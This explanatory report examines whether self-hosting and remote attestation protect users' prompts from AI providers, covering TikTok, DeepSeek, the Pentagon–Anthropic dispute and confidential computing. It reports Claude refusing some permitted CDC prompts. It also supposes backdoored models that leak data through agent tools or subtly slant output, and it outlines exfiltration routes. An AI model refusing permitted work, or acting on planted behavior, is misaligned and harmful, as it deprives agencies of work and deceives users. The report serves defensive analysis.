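The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law without a dissent in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on January 17, 2025, about a month after agreeing to hear the case. It applied a more lenient test than the D.C. Circuit, one that did not require Congress to choose the least restrictive remedy. The Court relied only on the danger of data collection, gave Congress's predictions "substantial deference", and stressed that its holding was narrow. It said the law's validity did not depend on whether the justices agreed that the government had chosen the best solution.

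The Department of Justice had gone further in its *Brief for the Respondent*, telling the justices that effective monitoring by a third party "would be impossible". Only Justice Gorsuch came close to agreeing, writing in a separate opinion that the software's size and complexity "may make it impossible" for law enforcement to detect violations.

Neither court relied on the classified evidence, so officials may have had better reasons than the public record shows. On that record, they had good grounds to call the remaining risk too high, but they did not prove that Oracle's review would have failed.

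### The 2026 joint venture

A year after the Supreme Court's ruling, the second Trump administration accepted an arrangement that, according to Fortune (2026), looks a lot like the one ByteDance had proposed years earlier. The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, was formed on January 22, 2026. American and global investors, including Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi, hold 80.1 percent, according to MLex's *TikTok sets up USDS joint venture under Trump executive order* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, making it the largest single shareholder, as Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) noted. TikTok's existing US entities kept advertising and e-commerce.

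In September 2025, an administration official outlined a plan to give the American side a licensed copy of the algorithm, with Oracle in charge of its security (Fortune, 2025). The venture promised to retrain the algorithm on American users' data, keep it in Oracle's cloud, and review source code continuously with Oracle's help, according to the announcement on Silver Lake's website. The venture also took over decisions about content moderation.

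Retraining is the most interesting of these promises because it could replace behavior that ByteDance had trained into the system. How much it replaces depends partly on whether the venture retrains the whole system or only part of it, which Senator Markey asked TikTok about in May 2026. It also depends on who writes the training code. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a think tank that had supported the law in court, objected that ByteDance would keep control of the app's source code and might be able to manipulate content through it.

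The foundation also thought the deal probably broke the 2024 law, which forbids a divested TikTok from cooperating with ByteDance on operating a recommendation algorithm. Markey said it violated the spirit of the law, if not the letter. The administration says the deal protects Americans from Chinese influence, but many national security experts doubt this, as Schifrin reported for PBS.

The new ownership answers one of the earlier objections. ByteDance has less power to pressure the people who supervise the code and the data, because they no longer work for a company it wholly owns. But a change of shareholders doesn't shorten the code or make a malicious function easier to recognize. Markey also pointed out that a more thorough review delays every update, including urgent security fixes. Either code review mattered less to the 2023 rejection than officials later suggested in court, or the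 2026 deal left a serious problem unsolved.

Outsiders have had little chance to assess the safeguards in the TikTok deal. More than four months after it closed, the companies had released few details, and Oracle had refused repeated requests to brief Senator Markey's staff. Markey (2026) was still asking Oracle whether its employees would review any source code. The public knew less about this arrangement, which the government had accepted, than about the one it had rejected.

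## Does running the model on one's own machines remove the provider's access?

A company that downloads an AI model's weights and runs them on its own machines doesn't need a connection to the provider. Kaspersky, by contrast, could send updates to its customers' computers every day, and the American government rejected every safeguard Kaspersky offered for that connection. Running the model locally seems to prevent the provider from collecting data, without anyone having to inspect code or believe a promise. How well this works depends on the other software on the machines and on where the next version of the model comes from.

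### A prompt in a hosted service

Suppose a lawyer pastes a draft contract into a provider's chat app. The app encrypts the text and sends it to the provider's servers. Encryption stops eavesdroppers on the network from reading it, but the provider's server decrypts it because the model needs readable text. A filter may check it for forbidden requests. Software then splits the text into tokens, the short pieces a model processes, and passes them to the machines that hold the weights, which calculate an answer and send it back. The provider usually saves the conversation so that the lawyer can return to it later.

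The provider can read the contract at almost every point after it arrives. An employee with the right permissions could copy it from the server's memory, the filter's logs or the saved conversation. If the provider rents its servers, the cloud company may be able to access it too. The app can also send data directly from the lawyer's phone to other companies, such as analytics companies. Trusted execution environments, the shielded areas of a processor that confidential computing relies on, could prevent some of this access, but only if the provider designs its service around them.

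### What South Korea found in DeepSeek's app

DeepSeek's own app is the best-documented case of a Chinese AI provider passing users' prompts to another company. In April 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, announced that DeepSeek had sent South Korean users' data to four or five companies in China and the United States without proper consent or a way to opt out, according to MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses* (2025). One of them was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. It received the text of users' prompts as well as details of their devices, networks and apps, according to The Express Tribune's *South Korea accuses China's DeepSeek of transferring data without consent*.

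Investigators detected "silent API calls" to ByteDance servers, according to *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. These are requests that an app sends to another company's computers without telling the user. Investigators can generally find them by routing a phone's traffic through a computer they control and listing the addresses the app contacts. Encryption hides the contents of the requests but not their destination. To read the contents, investigators can install their own security certificate on the phone so that the app accepts their computer as the real server, although some apps reject such certificates.

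This method covers only what leaves the phone. If DeepSeek had received the prompts and forwarded them from its own servers, the phone's traffic would not have shown it. *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025) reports that DeepSeek also gave the regulator documents about its overseas transfers. The finding about prompts may therefore rest partly on the company's own account.

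DeepSeek told the regulator that Volcano Engine was a separate legal entity from ByteDance, that it had sent the data to improve the user experience, and that it had blocked the transfer of prompts from April 10. The regulator recommended that DeepSeek immediately delete the prompts it had already transferred and appoint a representative in South Korea. If DeepSeek accepted within ten days, the recommendations would count as an official order and it would have to report on its compliance, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). Anyone with the right equipment can check that the app no longer contacts Volcano Engine, but confirming that no copy of the old prompts survives on a server in China is much harder.

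South Korea's finding proves that DeepSeek transferred data without disclosing it, but it doesn't prove espionage. DeepSeek was already subject to China's intelligence law, so agencies could demand users' prompts before the transfer. Sending the prompts to a second Chinese company gave agencies another place to demand them. Italy, Australia and some American states also banned or restricted DeepSeek after questioning how it stored user data, according to ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent*. These concerns were all about DeepSeek's hosted service. Someone who downloads the model's weights can run them without DeepSeek's app or servers.

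### The same prompt on the user's own server

If the lawyer's firm hosts the model, the lawyer's browser sends the contract to a server that the firm controls. Serving software, the program that runs the model and handles users' requests, has already loaded the model's weights into memory. It turns the contract into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

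The weights are only numbers in this arithmetic. To open a network connection, a program has to ask the operating system for one, and a table of numbers can't do that. A provider that wanted the firm's contracts would need some other way out of the machine:

- Bundled code: Developers of a new kind of model sometimes publish small programs with the weights, which tell the computer how to arrange the calculation. If the firm lets its software run them, they can do anything that the firm's account on that machine can do, including sending files elsewhere.
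- Unsafe file formats: Many developers used to publish weights in pickle, a format from the Python programming language. A pickle file can contain instructions as well as numbers, and the computer may carry them out as soon as it opens the file. The newer safetensors format stores only the numbers and a description of how they fit together.
- Serving software: This can come from the model's provider or from someone else. Some packages report usage statistics to their developers unless the operator turns this off, and any of them may contain a flaw that lets an attacker in.
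- Tools given to an agent: An agent is a model that can act through other programs, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. The model writes a request as text, and the software around it carries out the request. A model with planted behavior could slip a client's name into a web search, and the software would send it.

A careful firm can deal with most of the ordinary software risks by insisting on safetensors files, refusing bundled code it hasn't read, and getting its serving software from someone other than the model's provider. Tools are more difficult because they let the model's output affect what leaves the machine, and the firm usually wants the agent to use them. Even a simple chat window can leak data if it automatically loads pictures from web addresses the model writes, since the address can contain part of the contract.

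### Closing the network

The strongest precaution is to give the server no connection to outside networks. Malicious code in a weights file may still run, but it can't send anything over the internet. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), two congressional committees found that the Chinese military planned to take the same precaution in a project using models from four Chinese developers.

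When the machines are isolated, data and software get in and out mainly through people. Someone has to bring in new software and take out the results, and can transfer something they shouldn't in either direction. A dishonest employee can also still copy files. Isolation makes an agent much less useful, because the agent can't search the web, answer a customer's email or check a supplier's prices.

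Most businesses therefore need something less strict. With outbound traffic control, a firewall blocks every connection the server tries to start unless the destination is on an approved list. It also records blocked attempts, so the firm can see when the server tries to reach an unknown address. But data can still leak through an approved destination. If the list includes a code-sharing site, for example, an attacker can open an account there and collect whatever the agent posts. Data can also leak through internet address lookups, because a program can hide text in the name it looks up. Firms can filter for both, but someone has to think of each route and keep checking it.

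### Airbnb and DoorDash

In response to an investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, two American companies described how they run Chinese models. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models in customer support. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. It had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations, IANS reported.

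When an Airbnb guest asks for help, the message goes to Airbnb and then to a model on what House committees called "US-based service provider infrastructure", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Alibaba developed the model but doesn't need to receive the message. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. The committees acknowledged that hosting the models in the United States makes it much less likely that users' data will go directly to China. They had little reason to overstate this benefit, since their report argues for keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. However, the account of how the data moves comes from the companies' own documents, briefings and written answers.

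Airbnb still has to trust the contractor that runs the servers, and the guest has to trust both companies. American authorities can also legally demand data from an American host, so this arrangement would not satisfy a European official worried about the CLOUD Act. Self-hosting lets the user choose who can read the prompts, but someone else still can unless the user also owns the machines.

In an April 2026 letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee also warned of manipulated and suppressed output, which they listed first among three severe risks from Chinese models. Server location does not address this risk, because a customized Qwen model could slant an answer on an American server just as it could in China.

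The companies were also less exposed to withdrawal than it might seem. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. The copies it has already downloaded would keep running while it made the switch.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 lawsuit tested whether a provider can access a model after handing it over. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, had been using Claude Gov, a special version of Anthropic's model Claude, through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Anthropic said it had no access to the deployed copies. Anthropic is an American company, so the case did not involve foreign jurisdiction, and Claude is not open-weight.

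Anthropic and the Department of War disagreed over the contract because Anthropic prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, while the department demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. After Anthropic refused, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws in March 2026.

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the technical justification in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. In a declaration on March 17, he said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter the department's Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

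The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out Anthropic's response, which gave its account of the handover. A deployed model is static, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't interfere with the model. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the disputed restrictions. Changing the model requires training a replacement, which the cloud companies and the department test before approving it for use.

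This evidence came from Anthropic itself, but the government controlled the systems and had strong reason to disprove it. At a hearing on March 24, the government's lawyer didn't dispute that Anthropic lacked access after deployment. According to S&P Global, the lawyer conceded that the government had no evidence that Anthropic could update a model on Pentagon systems without the department's consent, though an audit was underway. Michael's second declaration, from the same day, dropped the warning about a sudden shutdown and discussed only the risk of updates. By the summer, the government was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version, and it said that real-time access was not its true concern.

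That retreat is good evidence that a well-designed handover can end a provider's access to a running model, but it doesn't show that every deployment is so well separated. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect and sometimes block activity that Anthropic considers harmful. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using this version, found that Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The court saw no sign of malice, but the provider's general rules had still interfered with an agency's work.

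The courts then split over whether the risk of altered updates was enough to exclude the company. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic. One of the two laws defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin found no articulable basis to suspect that Anthropic would do so. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin observed that many suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection, so only the department's lack of trust distinguished Anthropic from them. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

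On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority read the broader 2018 procurement law to cover the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, with or without a bad motive. Anthropic had denied having any kill switch, and the majority replied that the company shapes the behavior of future versions through training. It wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and sabotage and didn't cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

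The rulings disagree more about the law than about the technology, and neither depends on Anthropic being able to reach a deployed model. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, suggested setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time" because the model would still be unpredictable. The government's lawyer said the main issue was trust, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

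On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

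The D.C. Circuit's point about updates applies to foreign models too. A bank that self-hosts Qwen can keep the same file indefinitely, and Alibaba can't change it. But the bank will probably want a better version within a year, and each download gives Alibaba a new opportunity to plant something. The bank can test the new model before switching and keep the old one as a fallback. It then depends on Alibaba only occasionally instead of continuously, which is a real improvement even though the tests may miss something.

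### What self-hosting costs

The hardware alone can be expensive. If each of GLM-5's 744 billion weights takes up one byte, the model needs 744 gigabytes of fast memory just to hold them. Nvidia's H200, a processor designed for AI, has 141 gigabytes, so the firm would need at least six of them, and more to serve many people at once. These processors cost money even when idle. Judging by its figures, DoorDash had spent at least $125,000 on its 25 model families, but a company of its size can spread the cost over many uses. A small law firm would probably have to rent machines, whose owner might then be able to read the contracts.

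The firm also has to fix flaws in the serving software, control who can use the model, protect the logs and test every new version, which a hosted provider would otherwise do. It also can't assume that models will stay free. The House Homeland Security Committee found that new licenses from Chinese developers require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

Self-hosting also limits the choice of model to those whose providers are willing to hand over the weights. The chairmen of the two House committees said that American developers had yet to offer a downloadable model that matched the Chinese ones on price, performance and flexibility. An American company that switches to self-hosting to protect its data may therefore end up with a Chinese model. A European company can avoid American data demands by running a Chinese model on European machines, but it then depends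 on what the Chinese provider trained into the model.

Self-hosting doesn't remove planted behavior, because the weights are the same on any machine, but it does make a targeted attack harder to hide. A hosted provider could briefly serve an altered model to a single ministry, whereas the publisher of open weights normally gives everyone the same file, which any researcher can study. If nobody finds the planted behavior, isolating the model may not help. For example, a coding model on a server with no internet connection might insert a subtle flaw into a ministry's new tax website. Once the ministry's staff put the site online, an attacker who knows what to look for can exploit the flaw from anywhere, without the model ever contacting its provider.

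## What does remote attestation prove about a model running on someone else's machine?

Users who can't host a model themselves must send their documents to a machine someone else controls. Remote attestation lets them check, before they send anything, which software that machine has loaded and whether its operator can read the memory while the software runs.

### Hashes, signatures and protected memory

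A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify an operating system or a 744-gigabyte set of weights.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the owner signed exactly that message. Key pairs also work for encryption, where anyone with the public key can encrypt a message that only the holder of the private key can read.

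On an ordinary cloud server, the operator's software controls every customer's program and can read its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to block that access. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the two main TEEs for data-center processors, protect an entire virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never receives.

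### The check, step by step

The encryption helps users only if they know that it is on and which program is running behind it. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues had an acute version of this problem, because their company rents out computers that belong to strangers. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, describe how they use attestation to solve it. Without the details specific to their system, the procedure is roughly this:

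1. The chip maker builds a private signing key into each chip and issues a certificate, signed with its own key, that the chip is genuine. No software can read the chip's key.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the system hashes each component before running it, including the firmware and the core of the operating system. The processor keeps a running total, which it updates as *new value = hash(old value + hash of the component)*. The result, called the measurement, depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded.
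3. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory. Software inside creates its own pair of keys, and the private one never leaves that memory.
4. The user's device sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and the virtual machine's public key.
6. The user's device checks the signature and follows the certificates back to the chip maker's public key, which it already has. It also checks the nonce, so the operator can't replay an old report from a time when the machine ran different software.
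7. The device compares the measurement with the published one for software the user is willing to use.
8. If everything matches, the device encrypts the document with a one-time key, locks that key with the virtual machine's public key, and sends both. If anything doesn't match, it sends nothing.

Patidar and colleagues repeat the check about every 72 minutes. Nvidia, which makes most of the processors used for AI, says in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* that the check typically happens once, at startup. A single check still protects the user's encrypted data if the operator later restarts the machine with other software, because the private key disappears with the old memory and the new software can't open anything encrypted for the old one. Neither approach reliably catches an attacker who breaks into the approved software while it is running, because the measurement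 covers what the machine loaded, not everything that happened afterward.

### Adding the GPU

The graphics processor (GPU) does most of the arithmetic when a large model handles a prompt, so a check of the main processor alone leaves out most of the processing. Recent Nvidia GPUs have their own signing key and a confidential computing mode. In this mode, the GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with the main processor and signs a separate report on its hardware and settings.

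The user also has to know that the two reports come from the same computer, because an operator could otherwise combine a genuine processor report from one machine with a genuine GPU report from another. Patidar and colleagues put the GPU's report into a part of the processor's report that software can fill in, so the processor's signature covers both.

Encrypting the links between GPUs was harder. When Nvidia released its first confidential mode for a whole group of eight older H100 or H200 GPUs, it explained that the mode left those links unencrypted to save time. Someone able to tap the wiring inside the server might read the traffic. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts the links among up to eight GPUs, which is enough for a very large model such as GLM-5, which would need at least five Blackwell B200s at one byte per weight.

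Nvidia's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the encryption to a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, according to VentureBeat. Nvidia announced it in January 2026 and expected its partners to start selling it in the second half of the year (CRN Asia, *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, 2026). Attestation gets more complicated at that size. The program of the CC Summit (2026), a June industry conference, listed attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system among the challenges Nvidia would discuss.

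### What a ministry could conclude

Suppose a Danish ministry wants an American company's model to summarize a confidential negotiating brief. The model runs in a TEE in an American cloud, and the company has published the measurement of its software. The ministry's computer runs the check, finds that everything matches, and sends the brief. The model writes a summary, which the machine encrypts so that only the ministry can read it.

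| What the ministry would like to know | Does the signed report establish it? |
| --- | --- |
| Genuine Intel and Nvidia chips, in protected mode, produced the evidence | Yes, if the chip makers' keys are safe |
| The machine loaded the software with the published measurement | Yes, as of startup |
| The evidence is fresh | Yes, because it contains the ministry's nonce |
| Only the software in that virtual machine can open the brief | Yes, if the hardware protection holds |
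| The company's staff can't read the brief or keep a copy | Only if somebody has examined the software and found no way for the text to get out |
| The model is the one the company advertises | Only if the measured software also checks a hash of the weights |
| The summary is complete and fair | No |
| The service will still be available next month | No |

The first four answers depend on the chip maker being honest and on nobody using physical access to defeat the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks built into AI chips. Even with attestation, the company can still see that the ministry sent something, when, and roughly how long the text was.

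Suppose an American court orders the company to hand over the brief. If the software keeps no copy, the company has nothing readable to give. The court could instead order the company to make the software copy future documents. That change would alter the software's measurement, and the ministry's computer would not send anything, provided the ministry itself decides which measurements to accept. If the company supplies the list of accepted measurements, the court can order it to change the list too.

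One small American example of how to handle this is sol pbc's journaling app, which can send work to a model on Microsoft's cloud. According to *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), the app runs all the checks on the customer's own device and rejects processors with firmware below a minimum version. The accepted values are part of the app's open-source code, so the company can't change them from its servers and would have to release a new version that everyone can see. Customers still have to notice a bad version before installing it.

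Microsoft has argued to French deputies that customer-held keys and confidential computing leave it with no data to hand over. That argument is good if outsiders have examined the software and the customer controls the list of measurements. Otherwise, the customer still relies partly on Microsoft's promise.

### Why Apple puts its measurements in a public log

A provider could cheat the ministry without forging anything. It could write a version of its software that copies documents, give the ministry that version's measurement as the approved one, and give every other customer the measurement of a clean version. The signature, nonce and measurement would all pass the ministry's check. To catch this, the ministry would have to know that its approved measurement differed from everyone else's.

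Apple addressed this problem in Private Cloud Compute, the system that handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a public log where the company records the measurement of every software version it uses. The log is append-only, so Apple can't remove or alter an entry without detection. A customer's device encrypts its request only for servers whose measurement is in the log. To target one person with a special version, Apple would have to list that version where any security researcher could find it.

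Apple also makes it harder to target a particular user. An outside company relays each request and removes the device's IP address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the sender. Each device encrypts its request so that only a few of the servers can read it. An attacker who controlled one server would therefore see a small share of all requests but couldn't steer a chosen person's requests to it.

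Researchers can learn little from a hash in a log if they can't inspect the software it identifies, so Apple publishes the software too. It releases the binaries for every version of Private Cloud Compute, some of the security-critical source code, and tools that let researchers run the system on a Mac. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple also offered rewards for finding flaws that break the system's main guarantees.

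Britain's inspectors of Huawei equipment had to confirm separately that operators' machines ran the released binary. Attestation confirms this automatically for every request, but it doesn't show that the binary was built from a given source code. Outsiders can check that if they can build the same binary from published source. Apple publishes only part of its source, so for the rest they have to study the binary directly, which takes longer.

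Outside inspection may also be delayed, since Apple promised to publish each version within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if relevant updates are available. A harmful version could in principle run for weeks before outsiders could read it. The log would ensure that they eventually could, which probably deters a company with a reputation to protect, but is less reassuring for someone whose document has already been processed.

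Apple's server software leaves out general-purpose logging and the remote-access tools that engineers normally use to repair a server. Only a fixed set of measurements about the server's operation can leave the machine, and the software deletes each request after answering it. These choices make the binary easier to judge, because researchers have to check fewer ways that data could get out.

Until 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centers. In June, Apple extended it to Google's cloud, using Intel processors with TDX and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two added safeguards for hardware that Apple doesn't own. One is an append-only register of every machine in the fleet. The other is a requirement that attestation rest on at least two separate roots of trust, from independent vendors, for any component that could leak data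 if compromised. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google and Apple also built an open-source version of the software that manages the machines.

This is the most complete design any large company has described publicly, but it started as a preview. Apple said it would phase in the protections over the summer, and InfoQ (2026) reported that an updated security guide would follow later in the year. It also matters for the Danish ministry that Apple, Google, Intel and Nvidia, though independent of one another, are all American.

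### What it costs in speed

The extra encryption slows a model down, though the size of the slowdown varies a lot between tests. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two models on a single H100 in Google's cloud, with and without protection. With protection, users waited 21.8 percent longer for the first piece of an answer from the smaller model and 27.8 percent longer from the larger one. Total output fell by 15.0 percent for the smaller model and 17.5 percent for the larger. The paper's own figures, 17.7 and 21.1 percent, are higher because they divide the gap by the slower, protected speed instead of the normal speed.

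Two tests on Blackwell GPUs found much smaller losses. Nvidia advertises 98 percent of normal performance, and in its own test of a large Qwen model, output fell by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on the load. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports losses of about 1.5 percent on four GPUs and 3 percent on eight. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have a reason to want low numbers, but they also reported losses of 34 to 39 percent with standard serving software.

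Their explanation for the difference is convincing. The arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed. The delay comes from the instructions the main processor sends to the GPU, because each one takes about 12 millionths of a second longer in confidential mode. In one test, the processor sent about 185 instructions for each step of the answer, which added 2.28 milliseconds to the usual 4.51. Software that bundles the instructions avoids most of this delay. More direct protected links between processors and GPUs could also reduce it. Intel and AMD have developed such links, but *EnclaveX* (2026) notes that Nvidia had yet to support them.

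Traffic between GPUs causes a second performance loss, which software can't remove entirely and which varies with the kind of work. With fairly short prompts on eight GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found a loss of about 14 percent when the answers were also short, and about 1 percent when they were eight times as long. Training a model in confidential mode reduced performance by 10 to 13 percent. Even the largest loss in a well-configured test seems modest for a ministry with secret documents. None of these tests checked whether the protection works. Wang and colleagues had even switched off Secure Boot, a feature that stops a machine from starting with unapproved software.

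### Who offers attested inference

Apple, Meta and Google were already running attested AI services for consumers before September 2026. Meta's service summarizes WhatsApp messages, and Google's supports features on Pixel phones. Small hosts such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice offered attested services too. A business could also rent protected machines from Google or Microsoft and build its own service, as sol pbc did.

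Several disputes about data then made customers less willing to accept a provider's word. Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the company changed how long it keeps data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) found that companies increasingly wanted guaranteed control over their data. Providers had been offering "zero data retention", a contractual promise to delete prompts. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) points out that customers get no evidence that the software deletes them. In November, the model marketplace OpenRouter withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 of its listed services after an investigation found signs of privacy failures at several hosts.

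Cohere, a Canadian provider, began offering attested inference on September 16 at no extra charge. Its Model Vault runs on Intel or AMD processors with Nvidia GPUs, and Intel's verification service confirms that each machine starts in the approved configuration. A Cohere director said every answer comes with an attestation report, although Kerner found it unclear whether the check runs for every request or only at startup. Cohere plans to publish its serving software. Until it does, customers can confirm that the machine runs what Cohere approved, but they can't tell whether that software stores their prompts.

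OpenAI introduced a similar service, Private Inference, on September 29. On November 25, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a trial with a small group of business customers, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) notes that Anthropic has published a white paper on the subject. At the start of December, then, most users of the leading American models still could not check what happened to their prompts.

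Users of Chinese open-weight models don't have to wait for the provider to adopt TEEs, because any host can load the weights into one. Confidential AI, the company behind the Blackwell measurements, lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 on its website. The host can also be in the user's own country. In June, the Japanese companies Sakura Internet and Acompany ran a model on H200s in a Japanese data center with the data hidden from its operators, which they called a first for Japan (クラウド Watch (2026)). Running open weights in a third party's TEE addresses the fear of data collection better than most alternatives, since neither the Chinese provider nor the host can read the prompts if the software is sound.

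The market for models hosted in TEEs is still tiny. Miller estimates that hosts using TEEs handle at most 0.5 percent of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day.

### Accurate reports about harmful software

Attestation identifies the software that is running but doesn't show whether it is safe. If a serving program sends a copy of every prompt to an outside address, the chip will hash that program and sign the result like any other. The leak may not be malicious. Saving failed requests for engineers to study is normal in most online services, but here it would expose prompts that are meant to stay private.

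Phala's case is a warning, although few facts are public. In the autumn of 2026, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts, sent them to many AI hosts, and watched for attempts to use them. He detected some, and OpenRouter disconnected three hosts. Miller writes that Phala, which runs models only in TEEs, was apparently one of them. The prompts could have leaked before they reached the protected machine, or the software inside could have leaked them, so the case doesn't show that anyone broke the hardware. Customers who saw the "TEE" label but didn't run the attestation check themselves couldn't rule out either possibility.

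Intermediaries make this kind of leak more likely. If a reseller passes on a prompt that the user's own device has encrypted for the TEE, the reseller can't read it. But if the reseller receives the prompt in readable form and then encrypts it, attestation protects the prompt only after it leaves the reseller. Encrypted messaging services avoid this problem because only the people in a conversation can read it. An AI service has to decrypt the prompt somewhere, and Apple acknowledges that this rules out complete end-to-end encryption. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, remains unconvinced that TEE hardware makes up for this, as Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*.

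Remote attestation is even less able to detect behavior planted in the model. Suppose the provider trained the ministry's model to leave out one kind of legal risk whenever a brief mentions Greenland. The weights would have the correct hash, the software would keep no copy of the brief, and every check would pass, but the model could still mislead the ministry. It couldn't send the brief to its provider unless the software also let it search the web or use other tools, because the summary goes back encrypted to the ministry alone.

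A hash of the weights can at least show auditors that a model hasn't changed since somebody examined it. But attestation can also make a model harder to audit. Nvidia markets confidential computing as protection for a provider's weights as well as for customers' data. A provider could use it to run a secret model on a foreign customer's own servers, releasing the key to the weights only after those servers pass attestation. The customer could then keep its prompts on site, but it couldn't inspect the weights for planted behavior.

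## Does attestation still hold if the operator or the chip maker is the adversary?

The Danish ministry's check assumes that the chip maker is honest and that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Both assumptions are weaker when a foreign provider owns the building where the hardware sits, or when the chip maker answers to the government the ministry is worried about.

### What the hardware is designed to resist

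AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand a hostile hypervisor, the software a cloud company uses to run its customers' virtual machines. But AMD assumes that whoever physically holds the machine won't attack the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) points out that the same company usually runs the hypervisor and holds the machine, so the customer has to trust it not to attack the hardware while distrusting its software.

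Intel sets a similar limit for TDX. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) reports that both companies' encryption protects against passive physical attacks, such as reading memory chips taken out of a server, but that both exclude active tampering with a running machine.

This division makes sense against a hacker or a rogue administrator, who usually works remotely. It makes much less sense against a provider acting under a secret government order, because the provider's own technicians can open the server. AMD also does not guarantee that the service will stay available, since whoever controls the power can switch the machine off.

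### The attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, two academic groups published three attacks of this excluded kind. Each used an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Memory type | Protection broken | Cost of equipment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
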